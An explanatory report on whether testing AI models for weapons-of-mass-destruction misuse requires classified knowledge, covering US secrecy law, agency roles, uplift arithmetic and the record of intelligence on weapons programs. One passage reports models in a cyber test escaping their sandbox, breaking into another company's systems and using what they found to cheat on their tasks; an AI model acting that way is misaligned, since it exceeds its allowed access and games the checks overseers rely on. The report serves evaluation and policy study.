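# Whether assessing catastrophic AI misuse requires classified knowledge

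## What a misuse assessment is and what the security agencies keep secret

A misuse assessment is a judgment of how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model would help people who want to cause mass harm through nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber attacks. AI developers make these judgments before they release their most capable models, and several governments have set up testing bodies that do the same. Some specialists hold that nobody can assess misuse properly without secret weapons data, intelligence reports and the expertise of the national weapons laboratories. Others hold that most of what an assessor needs is already public, or that security agencies can share the rest in a form outsiders can use.

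A civilian tester might receive a model a few weeks before its release and have to say whether it would help someone build a weapon. If she asks about one stage of the work, the model may return two pages of confident technical prose. Even if she is a good scientist, she may not know whether the answer is correct, whether that stage is where weapon-builders get stuck, or whether they could have found the same material in a library. A colleague at a weapons laboratory might know all of this, but the law may forbid him to tell her.

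Civilian bodies are regularly in this position. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists among its past projects a joint pre-deployment test by the American and British AI institutes. Both institutes are part of civilian departments.

### The five steps of an assessment

An assessor describes the attacker, lists the hard steps of an attack, writes tests and answer keys, runs the tests, and compares the results with a threshold. In practice, assessors blur these steps together, and some never write the early ones down.

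A threat model describes who might attack, with what aims, skills and resources, and by what route. The attacker could be a lone graduate with a rented laboratory, for example, or a wealthy extremist group with several trained chemists. The choice matters because an explanation that would save the graduate a year might contain nothing the chemists don't already know.

Next, the assessor works out where attackers of that kind would fail. A model might help them if they lack knowledge, but its written answers may be of little use if they lack money, materials or laboratory experience. The tests should concentrate on obstacles that a model could plausibly help attackers overcome, since a high score on the easy parts of the work is little evidence of danger.

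Tests range from multiple-choice questions to long tasks that the model does with software tools. All but the simplest need an answer key, meaning the correct answers or expert criteria that graders use to mark the model's output. Errors in the key make the model look safer than it is when they mark correct answers wrong, and more dangerous when they give credit for plausible mistakes.

Assessors need elicitation and red teaming as well as set questions to test a model. Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more time or extra training on relevant material (fine-tuning). An assessor who skips this may underestimate the model. In red teaming, experts act as attackers, trying to get harmful help from the model and following up on its answers. President Biden ordered testing of AI models for nuclear risks in the White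 House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He asked for both automated tests and a means for human experts to do red teaming, with results from models without significant modification and, where appropriate, from fine-tuned ones.

The last step turns results into a verdict. A threshold is a level of danger, fixed in advance by the developer or the government, above which somebody has to act: add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release. Most thresholds refer in some way to uplift, the rise in an attacker's chance of success from using the model, compared with the other resources they have. What the attacker could do without the model is the baseline. If *p*₀ is the chance of success at the baseline and *p*₁ the chance with the model added, then

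uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Suppose a group with textbooks, search engines and a hired consultant would succeed one time in a hundred, and the model raises this to three in a hundred. The uplift is two percentage points, and the danger from that group has tripled. Both figures apply to only one threat model. A state with a mature weapons program has a baseline close to 1, so even a very knowledgeable model can add almost nothing. For a complete novice, the chance of success starts close to 0 and may stay there even with the model's help if the novice cannot get a necessary material.

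Nobody can measure *p*₀ and *p*₁ for a nuclear weapon by experiment, so assessors use substitutes. The closest is the human uplift study, in which researchers randomly assign people to do a safer, related task with or without a model and compare their results. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners of such studies and found methodological problems at every stage from design to interpretation. A cheaper substitute is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer administers and scores. It measures what the model can do, but the assessor must guess what a person would do with it. Official guidance on both methods is recent. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST says a draft on evaluating uplift is open for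 comment until February 22, 2027.

### Two systems of secrecy

The United States keeps information secret under two separate legal systems, and they treat the tester's problem differently.

Most American government secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It lets designated officials classify information that the government owns, produced or controls. The information must fall within a listed subject, such as intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The level depends on the expected damage to national security: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Classification under the order is meant to be temporary, so officials set a date or event for release. Most historically valuable records are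 declassified after 25 years, though agencies can exempt information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

Nuclear weapons information has its own classification system. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress defined Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has declassified or removed from the category. A new fact that fits this definition is Restricted Data without any official deciding so, even if the government neither owns nor produced it. This is the basis for the doctrine that such information is "born secret". Restricted Data stays secret until officials decide to release it, however many years pass.

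Biology, chemistry and computer security have no equivalent of Restricted Data. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone, without government money or information, may hold Restricted Data, but a university scientist who discovers something alarming about a pathogen under the same conditions does not hold a classified fact under the 2009 order. The legal background to the claim that an assessment needs classified knowledge is therefore different in the nuclear case than in the other three.

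Under both systems, access requires both a clearance and a need-to-know. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that the government may trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. The Energy Department grants its own clearances, known as Q and L, for Restricted Data. Need-to-know means that the person requires the specific information for an official task, and the holder of the information decides whether they do. An intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to see warhead drawings. If the tester obtained a clearance, she would still have to persuade the agency holding each file that her assessment depended on it.

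### Three things people call classified knowledge

People debating whether assessors need "classified knowledge" often don't distinguish between technical weapons data, intelligence about people and programs, and the experience of cleared staff. These three differ in content and in how easily people can pass them on.

Technical weapons data consists of designs, measurements, test results and the computer codes scientists built from them. In the nuclear field, most of it is Restricted Data. It stays useful for a long time because a measurement that was accurate decades ago is still accurate. It is recorded on paper or on disk, and a trained person who has it can check a model's answer against it.

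Intelligence concerns the people who might use such data. It covers which groups are trying to get a weapon, what money and staff they have, and what mistakes they have made. Agencies often classify it to protect how they obtained it. An intercepted call may contain no technical facts beyond those in a textbook, but publishing it would reveal to the callers that someone was listening. Intelligence also becomes outdated as groups break up, recruit and change plans.

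An engineer who has spent twenty years in a weapons laboratory can read a plausible plan and see where it would fail. This ability is largely tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so the government has no document to release. Much of it may not be secret. But the engineer also knows secrets, and a cautious engineer who is unsure what is classified will say nothing to a colleague without a clearance.

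The 2024 White House memorandum makes similar distinctions. For nuclear tests, it calls for facilities that can use "restricted data and relevant classified threat information", which are the technical data and the intelligence. For biology and chemistry, it calls for threat information from the Department of Homeland Security along with something closer to experience, namely expert help to "interpret and contextualize evaluation results".

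### Who holds what

Nuclear weapons data are held mainly by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American arsenal, and its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Those laboratories also employ most of the people with relevant experience. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence and code-making agency, holds intercepted communications and much of the government's knowledge of how to break into computer systems. Other intelligence agencies hold reports on foreign weapons programs and terrorist groups.

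The Commerce Department's testing center, part of NIST, holds little of this by design. Its charter, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That list does not include nuclear weapons. CAISSI is the main point of contact for companies, works with them by voluntary agreement, and coordinates with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

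The center has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The duties listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* are almost word for word the same as today's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump on September 29, 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The center's present name probably follows from that order, and CAISSI's recent documents use "SI" where earlier ones used "AI". Its place in government may be changing more than its charter. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, the administration planned in October to move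 three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with Commerce.

Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Ministry of Defence holds British nuclear weapons data and GCHQ holds signals intelligence, so UK AISI too would have to get any secrets it wanted from other bodies.

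The fullest public plan for using these holdings in AI testing was the October 2024 White House memorandum (NSM-25). The AI Safety Institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to test at least two leading models within 180 days. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was to assess nuclear and radiological risk and finish its first evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it. The plan also called for technical and legal means to move companies' models into government facilities quickly, which would spare the government from sending secret questions to the companies.

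For biology and chemistry, the agencies' assignment was more tentative. They were to produce a roadmap for future classified tests and run a pilot project at the Energy Department. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. Agencies were to send their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, to the institute, a civilian body with an unclassified mission. If any agency found a serious danger, the institute would warn the developer, and that warning might rest on classified information.

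President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new directive called the Biden document outdated and blamed it for burdening adoption with "ideological mandates". Parts of the old division of labor continue under other arrangements.

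| Risk | Duties under the October 2024 memorandum | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests; NSA develops classified ones | CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations under its charter; NSA has a new classified role under a June 2026 order |
| Biological and chemical | AI Safety Institute leads unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan classified ones | CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations; the instruction to plan classified ones has gone |
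| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department leads, mainly through the NNSA, with classified and unclassified tests | The instruction has gone, and NSPM-11 contains no open replacement |

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the NSA its new role. Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". An interagency group for testing national security risks has also survived the change of policy so far. The AI Safety Institute founded the group, and CAISI inherited it. According to NIST, it had participants from more than ten agencies in May 2026.

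The rules on testing models for nuclear risk are less clear. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Energy Department, the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, but their stated purpose is to secure American AI technology against threats such as theft. The directive also provides for a classified annex, which could contain testing duties that the public text omits. It leaves the departments' statutory powers intact, so the NNSA may continue testing models for nuclear risk without a presidential instruction. Anyone who uses Restricted Data in such a test must still comply with the Atomic Energy Act.

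## Where secret knowledge could change the verdict

When Britain founded the body that is now UK AISI, the government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. At least one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has partly agreed. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Marina Favaro, the company's national security policy lead, credited the US federal government with "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks. Anthropic also wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes such testing hard for a private company acting alone.

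None of these statements specifies what an assessor without a clearance would get wrong. She might grade an answer incorrectly, test the wrong step of an attack, or assume the wrong kind of attacker.

### What an uncleared tester could get wrong

Suppose a model describes one stage of building a nuclear weapon and gets a single quantity wrong. A physicist at a weapons laboratory could check the answer in a minute. A physicist without a clearance can check it against general physics, but many wrong answers would pass that test, and published books may omit the quantity because it is secret. If she calculates the true value herself, even on her own laptop, she may create Restricted Data under the born-secret doctrine, which Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* examines in relation to AI.

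The tester also has to decide which steps to ask about. A step that looks difficult in a textbook may have given real programs little trouble, while a routine workshop technique may have delayed them for years. If only the agencies that monitored those programs know which steps were hard, the tester will ask about the wrong one. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) wrote that companies lack the threat intelligence and other classified information needed to work out the most dangerous paths an enemy might take. They were discussing how to find out what hostile governments could do with their own models and training data, which goes well beyond product testing. For ordinary tests of commercial models, they expected most of the expertise to stay in the companies, with government institutes checking the quality of the work.

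Secret knowledge could also change the assessment of who is trying to misuse AI. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argued that developers concentrate on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglect states, organized groups, chemical weapons and explosives. In their view, the companies and their outside advisers cannot correct this alone because they lack classified intelligence on the threats. They also suggested that leading developers have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfill them. Their evidence for this last point is thin. They observe that some companies publish tests for pandemic risk but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks. Those companies might have skipped the other tests because they cost too much, or run them and kept the results private.

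### What attackers can already find

Most attackers don't have clearances either. A terrorist group can't read classified files any more than an uncleared tester can, and a model that learned from public text mostly hasn't seen them. Such a model can still help a user find, understand and combine public knowledge, and it can correct the user's mistakes. Assessors measure uplift against what the attacker could do without the model, so they need to know what is available in libraries, on the internet and from hired experts. They can learn most of this from open sources. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds that whatever the attacker still lacks matters as much as the model's help.

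*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published attempt to sort evaluations by who should develop them. This fifteen-author memo, based on a workshop, uses nine criteria, including the sensitivity of the information. The authors accept that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks can require classified data, and that private organizations find it difficult to develop tests from classified material on a large scale, and impossible for the most sensitive material. But they warn against overestimating how much of the work requires a security clearance. They point out that much of a biological evaluation can test how well a model gives guidance on methods or helps with a failed experiment, and neither subject is secret.

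They worked through three cases:

- Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, tested with deep access to the model. This could require classified information, so government institutes should develop the test in-house.
- Whether a model helps people toward a biological weapon by supplying public information, tested with a human uplift study. The information is probably not classified, so governments should fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to develop tests too.
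- Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, tested only through its inputs and outputs. Much of the necessary information is not classified, and the authors again favor outside groups.

The first two cases both concern biological weapons, so for these authors the need for secrets depends more on the question asked within a field than on the field itself. They did not work through a nuclear case, where their argument for outsiders would be weakest. They also did not identify a fact that the developer of the first test would need and could not get openly. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that they build on, is similarly tentative. It compared auditing across industries and measured sensitivity by the strictest secrecy rule that applies to a product's core information. It rated the cybersecurity of nuclear plants high and the life sciences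 low. It rated advanced AI "low", but added that the rating depends on the audit and could be high on average.

The reply from public knowledge has a gap, however, because some public information is wrong. If ten published accounts of a process disagree and one is correct, someone still has to recognize which one. A cleared scientist can do that when writing an answer key. If a model reliably picks the correct account, it gives an attacker something that a search engine does not, and an uncleared tester may not notice.

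One weakness of secret answer keys is that few people can correct them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's new role in cyber testing because the same official helps set the secret standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

### Showing danger and ruling it out

An assessor can try to show that a model is dangerous or that it isn't, and each task needs different evidence. Published work on the subject can seem contradictory because the writers have different tasks in mind.

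Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, noticed that the usual tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe. If it passes, critics can reasonably say that knowing facts isn't the same as planning an experiment. When models can plan experiments, critics can say that a beginner would not know what to ask, or could not carry out the advice. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue almost the opposite. They say a success proves that the model has at least that much ability, but a failure proves very little because the tester may not have found how to bring it out.

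These views can both be right because they address different questions. Righetti was asking what can be inferred about building a weapon from an accurate score, since building a weapon is much harder than passing any one test. Barnett and Thiergart were asking whether the score is accurate in the first place. A failed test is reassuring if the step it covers is necessary for the attack and the tester tried at least as hard as an attacker would.

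An attack route is a series of steps that must all succeed. There may be several routes, and the attacker needs only one. To show danger, an assessor has to find just one route on which every step looks passable, but to rule it out she has to find an obstacle on every route.

Secret knowledge is most obviously useful for showing that a model is dangerous. If one step in an attack is secret, a model might score highly on all the others and the attacker might still get stuck on that one. The assessor can avoid this problem only by watching a person or model complete the whole task. This is sometimes possible in computer security, where a model can try to break into a realistic practice network and the assessor needs no secret knowledge to see whether it succeeded. Righetti proposed a similar trial for biology, in which beginners would get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three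 months to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. No such trial is possible for a nuclear weapon, and even in biology testers mostly rely on substitutes, such as the multiple-choice test on making a pathogen that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes.

Ruling danger out can be much easier, because one or two open steps may be enough.

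### A ceiling from the open steps

Take an attack with five necessary steps. Four are openly known, and the fifth is secret. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the attacker's chances at the open steps when using the model, each one being the chance for a group that has already managed the open steps before it. Let *s* be the chance at the secret step for a group that has managed all four. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

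*P* = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d* × *s*.

Since *s* cannot be more than 1, *P* cannot be more than *a* × *b* × *c* × *d*. The tester can calculate this ceiling without knowing what the secret step is. The ceiling holds wherever the secret step comes in the sequence, and further secret steps could only lower *P*.

If the four steps other than the secret one have chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.012, or 1.2%. If a government has decided to act at 5%, the tester can clear the model for this attacker and this route, and nothing in the files on the secret step could change her verdict. If each of the four chances is 0.9, the ceiling is about 66%, and she can't tell whether the true figure reaches 5% without knowing the secret step's chance. The true figure is about 3% if that chance is 0.05, and 59% if it is 0.9.

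| Chances at the four open steps | Ceiling | If the secret step is 0.05 | If the secret step is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.06% | 1.1% |
| 0.7 each | 24% | 1.2% | 22% |
| 0.9 each | 66% | 3% | 59% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Secret knowledge can move the estimate anywhere between zero and the ceiling, a range that is small for a weak model and large for a strong one.

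An uncleared tester can work out how many times more likely a model makes an attack to succeed without knowing *s*, the chance of success at the secret step, as long as she is sure that the model doesn't help with that step. If the attacker's chance at each open step is 0.3 without the model and 0.9 with it, the chance of completing all the open steps rises from 0.8% to 66%. The overall chance of success then rises from 0.04% to 3% if *s* is 0.05, and from 0.7% to 59% if *s* is 0.9. Both are 81-fold increases, because *s* cancels out in the ratio. But she can't work out the rise in percentage points without knowing *s*. She also can't easily be sure that the model doesn't help with the secret step, since checking would require the classified knowledge she lacks.

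Models have been moving down the table, at least on written tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes models reaching the top of benchmarks that Anthropic and OpenAI used to judge biological ability. High scores on those tests do not show that a model is dangerous, but they remove the easiest evidence that it isn't. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted in the article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The ceiling is an inability argument, meaning a case for safety that relies on the model being unable to do the harm.

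Some open steps do not get easier as the model improves, though. CSIS notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. If the four open steps all depend on knowledge and each has a probability of 0.9, adding an open step for getting the material, with a probability of 0.02, lowers the ceiling from 66% to 1.3%. For a group without a supply of material, the secrets may be as irrelevant with an excellent model as with a poor one. A state with reactors and enrichment plants does not face this obstacle, and most cyberattacks have no comparable physical step, so in those cases the ceiling rises as the model improves.

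### Where the ceiling fails

The calculation assumes that the tester has listed every route. If a model finds another one, the ceiling for the listed route doesn't apply to it. An overlooked route with two steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success, would succeed 36% of the time, thirty times the ceiling in the first row of the table. CSIS recounts a similar incident in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own cyber tests. The models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the tasks they had been set.

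Cleared specialists could help here if some past program found a shortcut and an intelligence agency recorded it. They could also help if the secret is that a step in the textbooks is unnecessary. Removing the 0.3 step from the first row raises the ceiling from 1.2% to 4%. Only secrets that remove obstacles could overturn a verdict of "safe", since learning of another obstacle would confirm it. The files will not contain a route that nobody has ever used. Barnett and Thiergart think models may come up with such attacks because they learn from such different material than people do. Their example is a language model also trained on genomic data that spots a biological threat humans miss.

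The estimates for the steps may also be poor. Testers usually measure each step separately, with different volunteers or different sets of questions, and multiplying separate scores can give far too low a figure. Suppose five of ten groups can do the first step, four of those five can do the second, three of those four the third, and two of those three the last. The separate scores are again 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to 1.2%, but two of the ten groups complete the attack. A tester who has only separate scores, and does not know whether the same people tend to succeed at every step, cannot safely claim a ceiling below the smallest score, here 20%.

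Weak elicitation causes a similar error. If the tester gets only half of what an attacker would get from the model at each of the four steps, the true ceiling is 19%, sixteen times the 1.2% she calculated. Errors of this size have occurred. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With the better tools of a later project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component task might get what it is missing from material the user provides.

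A low ceiling on the chance of success also covers only one attempt by one group. If fifty groups each had an independent 1.2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 45%. A reader commenting on *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* made this point about beginners in biology, arguing that many people have some laboratory experience and each could try several times. Finding out how many groups are trying requires intelligence, and the answer could change the verdict on even a weak model.

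One response is to leave a margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do and making decisions conservatively. A government worried by anything above 5% might clear only models with a calculated ceiling below 0.3%, which would allow for the sixteenfold error. However, no margin can account for a route that is missing from the list. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), UK AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

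How far testers can trust their ceiling on the help a model could give depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart argue that misuse tests can work in principle if testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model, and that testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the chance to fine-tune. Testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a well-funded state, and the best information on what such a state could do is classified. Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less while models are no better than human experts, because a capable state might find it easier to do the work itself, and more once a model exceeds those experts or can automate an attack cheaply.

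## Describing the attacker: what intelligence on weapons programs and intentions adds

The number of people trying to cause mass harm, and the skills and materials they already have, can change the verdict on a model even if its test scores stay the same. An assessor can see how by writing the harm that a model adds as a sum over classes of attacker:

added harm = Σ *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*.

For each class, *N* is the number of attempts over some period, *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the uplift, and *L* is the loss from one successful attack, in deaths or money. The assessor multiplies the three terms for each class and adds the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same three factors for total risk. It treats the chance of success as the critical factor for setting thresholds because AI affects it most directly. It gives no values for attempts or losses in biology.

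Secret intelligence bears on all three terms, but mostly on the number of attempts.

| Term | What intelligence agencies may know | What others can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Which groups want a weapon and which are working on one | Past attacks, court records, accounts that AI companies ban |
| Uplift | A group's staff, money and materials, which determine its baseline | How much the model helps people of similar skill in a test |
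| Loss | The weapon and target a group has in mind | Public models of how an attack would spread or what it would damage |

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government expects 20 attempts by lone attackers over a decade and 0.5 by organized groups, or one every twenty years. In this invented example, a new model would raise the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% for each lone attempt and from 2% to 8% for each group attempt.

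| Attackers | Attempts per decade | Success without the model | Success with it | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 20 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.018 |
| Groups, first estimate | 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 0.03 |
| Groups, revised estimate | 0.05 | 2% | 8% | 0.003 |

If every successful attack does the same damage, groups account for most of the added harm on the first estimate, even though lone attackers make forty times as many attempts and the model multiplies their chance of success by ten, compared with four for groups. On that estimate, the test should use teams of people with relevant training. If the agencies learn that most of the suspected groups have broken up and lower the estimate to 0.05 attempts, groups add only a sixth as many successes as lone attackers do. The test should then simulate novices, even though the model has not changed.

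If their attacks do equal damage, the two classes pose equal risk at 0.3 group attempts per decade. If the agencies could say only that the number lies between 0.05 and 0.5, the assessor would have to test with both kinds of people. Even at 0.05 attempts, groups still pose the greater risk if a group's attack would do more than six times the damage of a lone attacker's.

The formula assumes that the model does not change how many people try, which may be wrong. If the prospect of help doubled the number of lone attempts to 40, expected successes by lone attackers would rise from 0.002 to 0.04, an increase of 0.038, which is about twice what the formula gives.

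In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk from a single class of attacker: individuals, or groups of up to five, who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimated how many people could make such a virus, how many would try each year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. In his main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan the attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

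Righetti estimated intent from case studies, interviews, forecasts and comparisons with other rare events. He assumed that about 0.3 per million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, and 0.03 per million science graduates, a figure that doubles in the AI scenario. His estimate of the yearly chance with AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five accomplished forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median of 0.6%, also with wide ranges. Secret intelligence might not narrow these ranges much, because someone working alone has few conversations for an agency to intercept. It should help more with organized groups and states, which have to recruit, buy and communicate.

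### How well the agencies have judged weapons programs

The best public evidence on how far to trust such intelligence comes from old cases that governments or historians later re-examined. In several, the agencies were badly wrong, either underestimating a weapons program or concluding that one existed when it did not.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its weapons program. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under civilian cover, including a supposed pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the program's full scale came out only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. American agencies had detected some of this work, and the CIA has released a heavily redacted interagency memorandum on Soviet efforts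 to derive new agents with advanced biotechnology. But in their 2012 history, the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and that of the 1980s only a little better. They learned far more from former Soviet scientists and other interviewees than from declassified records, though they could not see the reports that remain secret.

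U.S. intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's biological weapons program and later overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents. Iraq later admitted to making 30,165. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found in 2005 that this underestimate had influenced later judgments. In October 2002 the agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile laboratories. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that two trailers coalition forces had captured were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

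A foreign intelligence service had interviewed Curveball and refused to give the Americans direct access to him. CIA analysts trusted him partly because his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible. According to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, the commission's report mentioned that American contractors had replicated the design and found that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reported that Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that there had only been drawings. Even a working copy would have proved only that such a laboratory was possible. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that the commission's section on Iraq ends with an account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball's reliability.

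The nuclear part of the Iraq assessment gives less reason to expect weapons experts to settle questions of intent. The Energy Department argued that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were not meant for uranium centrifuges, and CIA analysts later accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets. But the department still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based partly on a reported uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. One of its analysts denied political pressure, but told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

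Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argue that such errors in biology occurred because analysts paid too much attention to equipment, materials and published science, and too little to whether the people in a program could work together and build tacit knowledge. If so, an agency could know everything a group has bought and still misjudge its baseline.

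American agencies missed the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo altogether. The cult had more than $1 billion in assets, recruited scientists, and made nerve agents including sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reported that American law enforcement and intelligence had not fully appreciated the danger before the attack. A senior official told Senate investigators that the cult's members "weren't on our radar screen". An assessor who had asked in 1994 how many wealthy private groups were developing chemical weapons would probably have received a count that omitted Aum, the most important one. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) later documented Aum's weapons work through interviews and correspondence with its former leaders.

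The al-Qaeda case is more mixed. In its *Case Study* of the group's work in Afghanistan, the WMD Commission judged that the agencies had correctly assessed that al-Qaeda had limited ability to cause mass casualties and probably had no nuclear device. But they had "entirely missed" the size of its effort on one biological agent, which the public text calls "Agent X". A counterterrorism official said the agencies might still not have understood that effort without a few papers found after the 2001 invasion. In a news story reprinted by the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2010), the former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen described the program as an attempt to make anthrax weapons. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader had hired two scientists, who worked on it separately. They obtained deadly strains and set up a laboratory, but apparently had not turned the bacteria into a weapon when they fled.

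Some of this error came from how the agencies divided the work. In 2000, some specialists in state weapons programs thought terrorism analysts were exaggerating the threat, since Afghanistan lacked the infrastructure for sophisticated weapons. The terrorism analysts were looking for cruder methods, and the two groups often did not work together. The agencies also neglected open evidence. The WMD Commission's *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* states that considerable information about al-Qaeda's biological program could have been known from public or government sources, with the details given in the classified version.

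These cases probably make the agencies look worse than they are, because inquiries follow failures and successes often stay secret. They are also more than twenty years old. Still, even correct judgments sometimes rested on little evidence. The commission found that analysts had no hard data for their conclusion that Osama bin Laden lacked a nuclear device. An assessor who receives an estimate of group attempts should therefore ask for a range and the evidence for it, and check whether the choice of test would change within that range. In the example above, the choice changes at 0.3.

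### What AI companies can see

AI companies can now see what people type into their models, a source of evidence about attackers that the agencies lacked in those cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons, either to develop software or to gather information and buy parts. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover this kind of work from recovered hardware and public sources.

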